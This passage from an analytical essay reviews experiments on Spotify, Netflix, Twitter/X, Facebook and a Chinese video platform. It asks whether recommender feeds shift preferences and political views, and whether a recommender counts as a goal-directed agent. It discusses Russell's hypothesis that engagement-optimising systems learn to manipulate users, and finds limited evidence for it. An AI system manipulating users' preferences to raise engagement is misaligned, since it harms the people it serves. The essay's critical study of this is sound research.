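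The paper's appendix follows the same users until mid-July. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared, including those outside the home page. The two groups saw podcast recommendations about equally often during this period, so it comes close to a proper test of whether the change lasted, and it mostly didn't. (Spotify gave everyone the personalized version in late May, which would have narrowed any remaining gap.)

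The treatment was also very mild. The ten suggestions never changed, and the row disappeared as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. We can conclude little from this about someone who has spent an hour a day on TikTok for four years.

### A million Netflix users per group

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate how much of what people watch on Netflix comes from their tastes and how much comes from the home page. Their model scores each title for each user as follows:

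appeal = match with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

The model estimates users' tastes from what they have watched before. The bonus depends on the title and how prominently the page displays it. The researchers fitted the model to data from about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025.

The researchers then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as unscripted shows or films, and less of a random selection of other titles. The researchers measured whether users who would have watched the demoted titles watched something else on Netflix or didn't watch Netflix at all. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

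This experiment changed how noticeable each title was (its salience), so it shows what people watch while some titles are easier to see. The study doesn't report whether people who had seen more unscripted shows kept choosing them after their home pages went back to normal.

The model can't fill that gap. The researchers defined its bonus to disappear as soon as a title leaves the page. Its estimate of a user's tastes changes with each title watched, but someone who watches a second dating show may have acquired the taste from the first or may always have had it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in telling these two explanations apart.

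The study is more useful for showing how easily successful matching can be mistaken for influence. The invented figures below give the chance that someone watches a particular title.

| | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1% | 3% |
| User the system would recommend it to | 15% | 29% |

A user whom the system picks and who gets the recommendation is 28 percentage points more likely to watch than an average user who doesn't get it. Fourteen of those points would exist without the recommendation, because the system picks users who are already more likely to watch. Two points are the effect of a recommendation on an average user. The other 12 arise because recommendations have a larger effect on the users the system picks.

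Across Netflix titles, the model's estimates of these shares are 51.3, 6.8 and 41.9 percent. About half of the apparent influence is therefore good selection, and the rest doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. In the researchers' simulations, replacing Netflix's recommender with a list of popular titles would cut engagement by 12 percent, and replacing it with an older type of personalized recommender would cut engagement by 4 percent. Better matching alone can evidently raise engagement a good deal.

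### A bedtime reminder that backfired

The longest-lasting effect comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the field experiment on a campaign for social good. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record friendly clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

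During the week of the campaign, late-night use was 14.75 percent higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. The boost had directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

The two groups' feeds still differed during the two months after the boost ended, so the lasting effect may not be a preference shift. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the treated group's recommendations was 3.9 percent higher than in the other group's, and the shares of anime, sports and celebrity videos were also higher. The researchers think that the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that it corrected this because of how they responded to the reminders. If so, the boost changed the recommendations, and that change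 remained after the platform removed the boost.

In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown. The researchers favour the explanation that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that people had become more willing to watch in general, although time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

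Another possibility is that users formed a late-night habit. The difference in total use was no longer detectable after the sixth week, but the difference in late-night use continued. The platform could have tested this by giving both groups recommendations from a copy of the system trained only on data from before the campaign. Any remaining difference would then have come from the users.

### Does engagement show what people want?

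These experiments measure behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

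Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices very slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm picked were also considerably angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but given these ratings, the extra time isn't good evidence that they wanted what it showed them.

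Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer tweets came from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated preferences differed from their engagement but were not always more generous.

The audit examined each feed only once, so it can't show whether anyone's preferences had changed. It is slight evidence against the idea that Twitter had taught its users to want whatever it showed them, since people who had fully adapted to the feed would presumably have asked for more of its political tweets. They could still have developed a habit of reacting to such tweets without approving of that habit.

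A later study of X suggests that the mismatch might come from the ranking rather than from the accounts people follow. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to post things that fitted their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with users’ own, at −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

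Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. A system that gives replies a high weight, as Twitter's 2023 code did, could therefore learn to show people posts they object to, without changing what they value. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on individual behaviour are also limited to 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and few of those actions were replies.

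### Feeds that people made by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a better news feed. In a survey beforehand, participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds to show how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

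The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had it. Of the 38 people whose preferences they seem to have measured, just four had no gap, but the standard for having one was loose. People met it if they reacted to a low-quality post and gave that kind of post one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is hardly a rejection.

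In the interviews, participants arranged posts from a set of 15 for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by how much engagement each had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random selections did, and had more trustworthy sources near the top. One participant described the engagement feed as a "war zone", and most found their own versions more satisfying.

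Four of the 20 produced something close to the engagement feed anyway. Two did so on purpose, including one who reasoned that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable.

The comparison feed wasn't personalized, so it was cruder than anything a platform would use. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to choose for someone else, so they would be less tempted to make themselves look good. Their choices probably reflected what they think people ought to see, which may differ from what they would enjoy themselves. A feed full of fact-checks might lose its appeal within a few days.

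### Regret without a change in taste

Kleinberg and colleagues show mathematically that people can regret an evening of scrolling, and feel that the app has changed them, while their preferences stay the same. They compare this to eating potato chips at a party, where a guest who empties the bowl might want the host to refill it or might hope the host will take it away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and the time would have been worth W elsewhere. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but the impulsive side may keep going. The expected results of a visit are:

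net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after that. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", from the British word for food that makes you want more. The table uses invented values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and changes only p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Items viewed after having had enough | Net benefit |
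|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (would be 19) | 0 (would be 9) | 0 (would be −4) |

As the content becomes more moreish, the user views more and benefits less. In the last row, the user's reflective side expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stops opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. The paper proves that if a platform can vary only p, engagement is highest at the setting where the user gains nothing from the visit.

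A platform that observes only the length of visits can't detect this. With p = 0.8, the user views 14 items and gains 1. If the platform replaced the moreish content with items that held the reflective side's interest for longer, with q at about 0.93, the user would still view 14 items but gain 7. In other cases, moreish content is also more valuable, and engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The researchers therefore advise platforms to learn which content resembles chips and which resembles salad.

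The user's tastes never change in this model. The researchers deliberately left out the effect of past consumption on how much someone benefits from consuming later, which is a feature of standard models of addiction. They also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which not everyone would accept. The model doesn't prove that regret usually arises this way, but it does mean that regret and long sessions aren't by themselves evidence of a preference shift. If the platform went back to less moreish content, this user would immediately return to shorter visits, whereas someone whose tastes had changed would not.

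### Which links in the argument have support?

Russell's argument depends on recommendations changing preferences, but the Spotify and Netflix experiments strongly support only the weaker claim that they change choices. Spotify checked whether the change lasted and found that it mostly faded. This is some evidence against a quick, lasting shift in preferences, at least for podcasts. It doesn't show that tastes are fixed, because none of these studies randomly assigned people to different recommendations for years.

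The argument also depends on some preferences producing more engagement than others, and none of these studies measured whether people whose tastes had changed went on to engage more. The premise that the system can learn what increases engagement has better support. The bedtime campaign suggests that a working recommender can pick up a small disturbance and keep the more engaging result for weeks. But the recommender may have learned only which videos people already liked, which is much easier than learning how a video will change them.

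One experiment could test both missing links. A platform would give two random groups different recommendations for a year. For several months after that, both groups would get the same recommendations from a system that hadn't learned from that year's data. Researchers would record what people searched for without prompting and how much they watched. A third group would receive only information about the recommended material.

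## Does a feed algorithm change political attitudes?

In large experiments in 2020, turning off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram for three months had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. A large experiment on X in 2023 found that turning the algorithm on for seven weeks moved some political opinions to the right. These results can both be true, because turning an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo the effects it had while it was on.

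These experiments measure opinions, which can change because of new information alone, so they don't apply the stricter test for a preference shift.

### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

The case that feeds matter less than people think rests largely on a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform.

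People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their attitudes didn't measurably change, including their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

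Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested concerns about echo chambers in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they ranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics lower in the feed. These sources then supplied 36.2 percent of the feed, compared with 53.7 percent in the comparison group. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably. They also found that only about a fifth of American Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

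Another result from the project came out in July 2026 and is described by misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months, the project's researchers removed posts by known spreaders of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure fell by about 70 percent, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed.

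### Objections to the Meta experiments

The best-known objection is that, for part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent.

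This matters most for the finding that the algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but it doesn't prove that attitudes would have moved in an ordinary year. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they didn't report the emergency changes.

The experiments also changed little of the political content people saw. About 7 percent of the median Facebook user's feed was political, and the experiment on untrustworthy sources removed about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all like-minded posts, partly because even a post that isn't about politics can signal which side someone is on. Defenders of the results can also reply that small effects are to be expected if most feeds contain little politics.

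A null result can also miss small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude, which is enough to move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 55th percentile.

Milli and colleagues raise another problem, which is that ranking may change what politicians, journalists and ordinary users choose to post, and people with a chronological feed see those posts too. Comparing them with people who have a ranked feed can't detect an effect that both groups share. In the researchers' audit of Twitter, people felt worse about the other party after reading tweets the algorithm had picked than after reading the newest ones, but these were reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

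### YouTube and the filter bubble

Studies of YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people more and more of what they already agree with. In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. Some kept copying those people, while others then switched to following only YouTube's recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing, especially for accounts that had copied heavy viewers of partisan videos.

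This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was steering people towards extreme videos at that time. It only covers YouTube after the company changed its algorithm in 2019, so it doesn't show whether the earlier version did so. The accounts also had no opinions to change, so it can't show whether the recommendations affected political attitudes.

Liu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos and made its recommendations either balanced or politically slanted. The slant had limited effects on policy attitudes. But the exposure was short, and Stray, Baker and colleagues warn in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones.

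A feed can also influence people without creating a filter bubble. For example, it could show everyone somewhat more material from one political side, including people who disagree with that side. X's algorithm seems to have done this.

### Turning X's algorithm on

The Meta experiments took something away from people who already used ranked feeds. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them, partly because they thought this raised fewer ethical concerns. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing algorithmic ranking. They could do this without the company's help because X let users choose between "For You", which its algorithm ranked, and "Following", which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed.

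The final sample was 4,965 Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 85 percent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

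Random assignment produced two experiments, one for each starting feed. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, 580 turned the algorithm on and 626 didn't. Among the 3,759 who started with the algorithm, 1,841 turned it off and 1,918 kept it. The table shows the effect of switching in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals for turning the algorithm on.

| Outcome | Turning it on | Turning it off |
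|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

None of the effects of turning the algorithm off was statistically significant. The intervals for turning it on are wide, and several come close to zero. The evidence for an effect of turning it on is stronger when the researchers combine all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

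Turning the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02, in the same direction as turning it on. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a reversal as large as the original effect is very unlikely.

Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with. Opinions on a current issue may be easier to change in seven weeks than a long-held party loyalty. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

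### Accounts that people keep following

To compare the two feeds, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 percent in the algorithmic one. Political activists' share was higher in the algorithmic feed, at 27.3 percent compared with 21.5, and so was the share of conservative posts, at 17.1 percent compared with 14.6. The share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher, but they were still more common than conservative posts in this sample. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

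The algorithm also affected whom people followed. After the experiment, 11.7 percent of those who had turned it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had kept the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative activists. People who turned the algorithm off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

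A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. The researchers found that turning the algorithm on changed even this feed, which then contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts.

Suppose a woman sees two activist posts a day from accounts she chose herself. X's algorithm adds four more from activists she doesn't know, and she follows three of them. When she turns the algorithm off, she still sees five activist posts a day. An experiment that compares her with people who kept the algorithm would find a difference of only one post. But she still sees three more than she did before the algorithm, and if her opinions changed while she used it, they may not change back.

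Most participants in the Meta experiments were in a similar position, since Facebook had ranked its main feed for years. Turning off the algorithm can show what happens when people leave it, but very little about the effects of earlier exposure, because both groups had that exposure and still followed the accounts they had found through it.

Gauthier and colleagues think this may also explain why experiments that pay people to leave Facebook have had political effects. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarization. Leaving in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform removes the followed accounts along with everything else on it.

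The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says that the followed accounts explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. The paper says only that they help to explain it, which is fairer because the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 2,387 people and didn't randomly vary whom people followed. Someone could have become more conservative for another reason and then followed conservative accounts.

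The experiment also couldn't remove existing differences between the two starting groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more often. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't change the results, but people who turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control. They might react more strongly to an unfamiliar feed than most users would.

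### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as a whole, but in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser and saw at least some politics there. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension could move political posts that expressed at least four of them.

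After three days with no changes, some participants spent a week with these posts pushed far down their feeds. Others had more of them pushed up, and each group had its own comparison group. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (interval 0.2 to 4.8).

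Reordering a real feed changed affective polarization in this experiment but not in the Meta studies. One reason may be that this extension moved only the posts most likely to make people hostile, whereas a chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once, some of which may cancel out. But the researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling but showed no significant difference in the survey afterwards.

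The later experiment by Stray and colleagues was longer and larger, covering 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings that researchers designed to reduce hostility or improve people's knowledge of the news. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up the feed and moved insults and outrage down. Another added stories from 95 credible news sources.

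Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. That is less than a quarter of the change Gauthier and colleagues found in opinions on policy and news, and Nyhan and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. The index was also one of ten main outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and the rankings had no effect on any of them, there would still be about a 40 percent chance of at least one passing the usual test for significance. The result is more believable because the estimated effects of all five rankings were in the same direction and it agrees with the earlier experiment on X.

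The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform using such a ranking for everyone would therefore produce a larger effect, particularly if people who post for attention adapted to it. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

### Is the effect large?

These studies support the claim that a feed's ranking can affect political opinion, but the effects found so far are small for any one person. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be hard to notice in a friend, and a shift of 0.027 would be impossible to notice.

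Researchers often make such numbers sound bigger by comparing them with national trends. Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect with about three years of rising polarization, and Stray and colleagues with about two and a half. But the national figures describe a lasting change in the population, while these experiments measured people during the changed ranking or the day after it ended, so effects of the same size can differ in importance.

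Small effects on individuals can add up, because a platform can change everyone's ranking at once. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra estimates that about 54 million Americans use X. If the effect on views of the Trump investigations applied to all of them, about three million people would have changed their answer. That figure is unreliable, however, because the effect was estimated from active users who had chosen the chronological feed and then left it, while most people on X were already using the algorithm.

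Seven weeks is also too short to establish what the effect would be after several years. It could grow as people follow more accounts, or level off once the people most open to persuasion have changed their views.

### Does changing opinions bring in more engagement?

Russell's argument holds only if the changed opinions also raise later engagement and the system chooses posts partly for that reason. Someone might click on an activist's post because it is gripping and then come to agree with it, but the platform would have gotten the click even if the person's opinion hadn't changed.

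The table sets the change in attitudes beside the change in use for each experiment.

| What changed | Attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram's algorithms turned off | No detectable change | Much less time |
| X's algorithm turned on | More conservative on policy and news | More engagement |
| X's algorithm turned off | No detectable change | Slightly less engagement, not significant |
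| Hostile posts moved down or up on X | Warmer or colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Five alternative rankings | Slightly less polarized | More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit |

Political attitudes changed and engagement rose together only when people turned on X's algorithm. Even then, the posts could have caused each change separately. The algorithm picks posts that attract a lot of likes and comments, so people would probably have used X more even if their politics had stayed the same. Nobody compared people with the same feed to see whether those whose opinions had changed later clicked more.

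Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that attitude changes may be a by-product of ranking posts for attention. On this view, X promoted whatever was most engaging, which in the United States in 2023 was often conservative. A myopic system could do this without modeling anyone's politics. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on a platform owner's preferences, and their experiment ran after Elon Musk bought Twitter. An earlier study they cite found that the algorithm already favored right-wing content before the purchase, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation. Neither explanation requires a system that is rewarded for changing users.

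These results give little support to Russell's further claim that more extreme people are more profitable because they click more predictably. Republicans and independents on X moved further in a direction many of them already leaned, which is consistent with a drift towards the extremes, but affective polarization didn't rise. In the experiment with hostile posts, people shared and liked slightly more when they saw more hostile posts and slightly less when they saw fewer, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

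The results for the five alternative rankings are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that X profits from hostility. The rankings left people slightly less polarized, yet time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) a day. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes. The rankings changed the posts people saw as well as their attitudes, so we can't tell from either number how much a less hostile user is worth to a platform.

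## Is a recommender an agent or a ranking function?

A recommender can be both, because people often use the two terms for different parts of the same system. The program that sorts the posts in someone's feed is a ranking function. The larger process that records clicks, retrains the program and keeps whichever version gets the most clicks behaves more like something with a goal.

The difference between an agent and a ranking function matters for Russell's argument. The experiments on X suggest that a feed can change some opinions, but the change could be either a side effect or a strategy. Engineers can often stop a side effect by removing its cause, but a system that scores higher on its objective when opinions change, and can adapt, may find another way to change them.

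### The case for an agent

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman argued in 2018 that a recommender is an agent because it has a goal, chooses actions, learns from feedback and acts on an environment of users. Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo give the definitions behind this view in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*. An agent is any system whose actions change its environment. It is autonomous if its internal state and past interactions determine what it does, rather than an outside controller. It is goal-driven if an observer can model it as choosing the action with the best expected result, and if it achieves that result better than random choices would.

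YouTube's recommender meets all these conditions. Its actions are the videos it shows people, its feedback is what they click and how long they watch, and employees don't pick the individual recommendations. The definitions don't require it to understand the videos.

The best reply is that these conditions are very easy to meet. Cristianini and colleagues count thermostats, automatic doors and plants as autonomous agents. They also count an excavator with a driver, though not an excavator alone. We therefore learn little about whether YouTube's recommender will manipulate anyone by calling it an agent in this sense, since a thermostat is also one and reaches its target without changing what temperature people find comfortable.

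Burr and colleagues also described ways such an agent can influence someone, ranging from coercion through nudging to persuasion. Roughly, coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, nudging makes one option easier to take, and persuasion offers a reason to take it. All three can change what people do in the moment without changing what they like. A video app that forces people to watch an advertisement first comes close to coercion. Autoplay is a nudge, since the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. A label like "because you watched" is mild persuasion. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Netflix and Spotify have found that explaining recommendations makes them more persuasive.

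### Social machines

Cristianini and colleagues place the goal in YouTube's code and its users together, not in the code alone. They treat the combination as a social machine, in which people and technology interact through a structured interface to do something none of them could do separately. The term dates from 1999, but an assembly line is a much older example.

The ESP Game, an online guessing game, shows how the goal of a social machine can differ from the goals of the people in it. The game paired strangers at random, showed them the same image and gave them points if they typed the same word. They couldn't communicate, so the best strategy was to type a word that described the image. The players wanted points, and the machine collected accurate labels. According to Cristianini and colleagues, 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. Similarly, an eBay auction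 finds the person who will pay the most, although every bidder would rather hide their maximum and pay less.

On YouTube, each person's viewing affects what the system recommends to others. Users may want to be entertained in as little time as possible, and designers may want people to find relevant and beneficial videos, while the system maximizes clicks and watch time. Cristianini and colleagues conclude that the goal belongs to the whole arrangement, which no single part controls.

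This helps explain why companies struggle to control their own feeds. But Cristianini and colleagues also argue that a designer's intentions don't determine a system's purpose. They rely on a principle from Stafford Beer, a theorist of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), that the purpose of a system is what it does. Taken literally, this makes every effect of a system one of its purposes, so nothing counts as a side effect. The purposes of Facebook's feed in 2019 would have included both spreading outrage and using electricity. The dispute about preference shifts is largely about whether they are side effects, so this definition can't help settle it.

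### The case for a ranking function

Narayanan's essay supports the view that a recommender is a ranking function rather than an agent, though he doesn't present it as an argument about agency. The logic of a recommender is simple. It estimates how similar users responded to similar posts. Narayanan says the algorithms don't contain deep insights into what hooks people, though this is easy to imagine because social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists. Psychological expertise helps in designing the apps' interfaces, while the algorithms mostly look for patterns in records of behaviour.

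His example is advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that if 0.1 percent click on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it as a success. The system doesn't record everyone else's disgust, so the advertisements it selects can look like the work of someone who enjoys disgusting people.

The predictions are also poor for individuals. Even on TikTok, users engage with very few of the posts recommended to them, so the recommender doesn't look much like a skilled manipulator.

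That is good evidence against the all-knowing algorithm that some users describe, but weaker evidence against agency, because a system can pursue a goal and usually fail, as a bad chess player does. Suppose people engage with 0.1 percent of randomly chosen posts and 0.8 percent of recommended ones. The recommender fails more than 99 percent of the time but does eight times as well as chance, and Cristianini and colleagues require only that an agent do better than chance. Simplicity doesn't rule out a goal either, since even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a set temperature.

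Narayanan still blames engagement optimization for harms beyond feeds that cater to quick reactions. Creators face unpredictable incomes because small differences in engagement can compound, so that a video 10 percent more engaging than another reaches a hundred times as many people. Society suffers when fields like science and journalism come to depend on feeds, which reward posts for reasons unrelated to those fields' standards. He expects these problems to persist even if companies become more transparent, spend more on moderation and give users more control.

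He is also closer to the social machine view than he might seem. He attributes YouTube "rabbit holes" to the interaction between the algorithm and its users, rather than to either alone. The remaining dispute is whether it helps to say that this combination has a goal.

### Does assuming a goal improve prediction?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical way to decide whether something is an agent. You treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if this method usefully predicts its behaviour, whether or not the object is conscious.

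MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They compare the predictions of a model that assumes a goal with random guessing:

score = average log(probability given to the actual choice) − log(probability under random guessing)

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and heads towards some cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model based on the assumption that the mouse is after cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The model's average log probability is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A recommender that picked the more clickable of two posts 80 percent of the time would likewise score 0.19 for clicks.

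A mouse can score above zero on this measure without being good at finding cheese. In small simulations, MacDermott and colleagues found that even a perfect strategy scored lower when the goal was easier to reach, since many other strategies would have reached it too. For the same reason, long viewing sessions are weak evidence about a feed's goal if people would have watched almost anything.

The result depends heavily on which goal researchers consider. Every predictable system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. We can perfectly predict a chronological feed by assuming its goal is to put the newest post at the top, but the rule "newest first" predicts it just as well. Its score for the goal of getting clicks should be close to zero, unless the newest posts happen to be the most clickable.

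Whether it helps to assume a feed has goals also depends on who is making the prediction. Someone who knew how often people clicked each post could predict a click-maximizing feed fairly well just by assuming it wants clicks. Ordinary users don't have that information, and an engineer with the code may not need to assume anything about goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only shows how well a particular model fits a system. It is hard to decide, for example, how specific the goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later. Likewise, a recommender pursuing "more clicks" and one pursuing "more clicks from people who will return tomorrow" may produce nearly the same feed, so we can only tell which goal fits from the cases where the feeds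 differ.

The measure also assumes a single agent in an environment that isn't reasoning about it. If two mice want the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of options grows. Feeds have this problem too, since the person who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated was trying to predict the recommender while it was learning to predict them.

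These are strong objections to treating the score as a fact about the recommender alone. But some goals still predict a feed much better than others, so not every description is equally good.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. An agent would act differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be ideal for blocking water, but it fails the test because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

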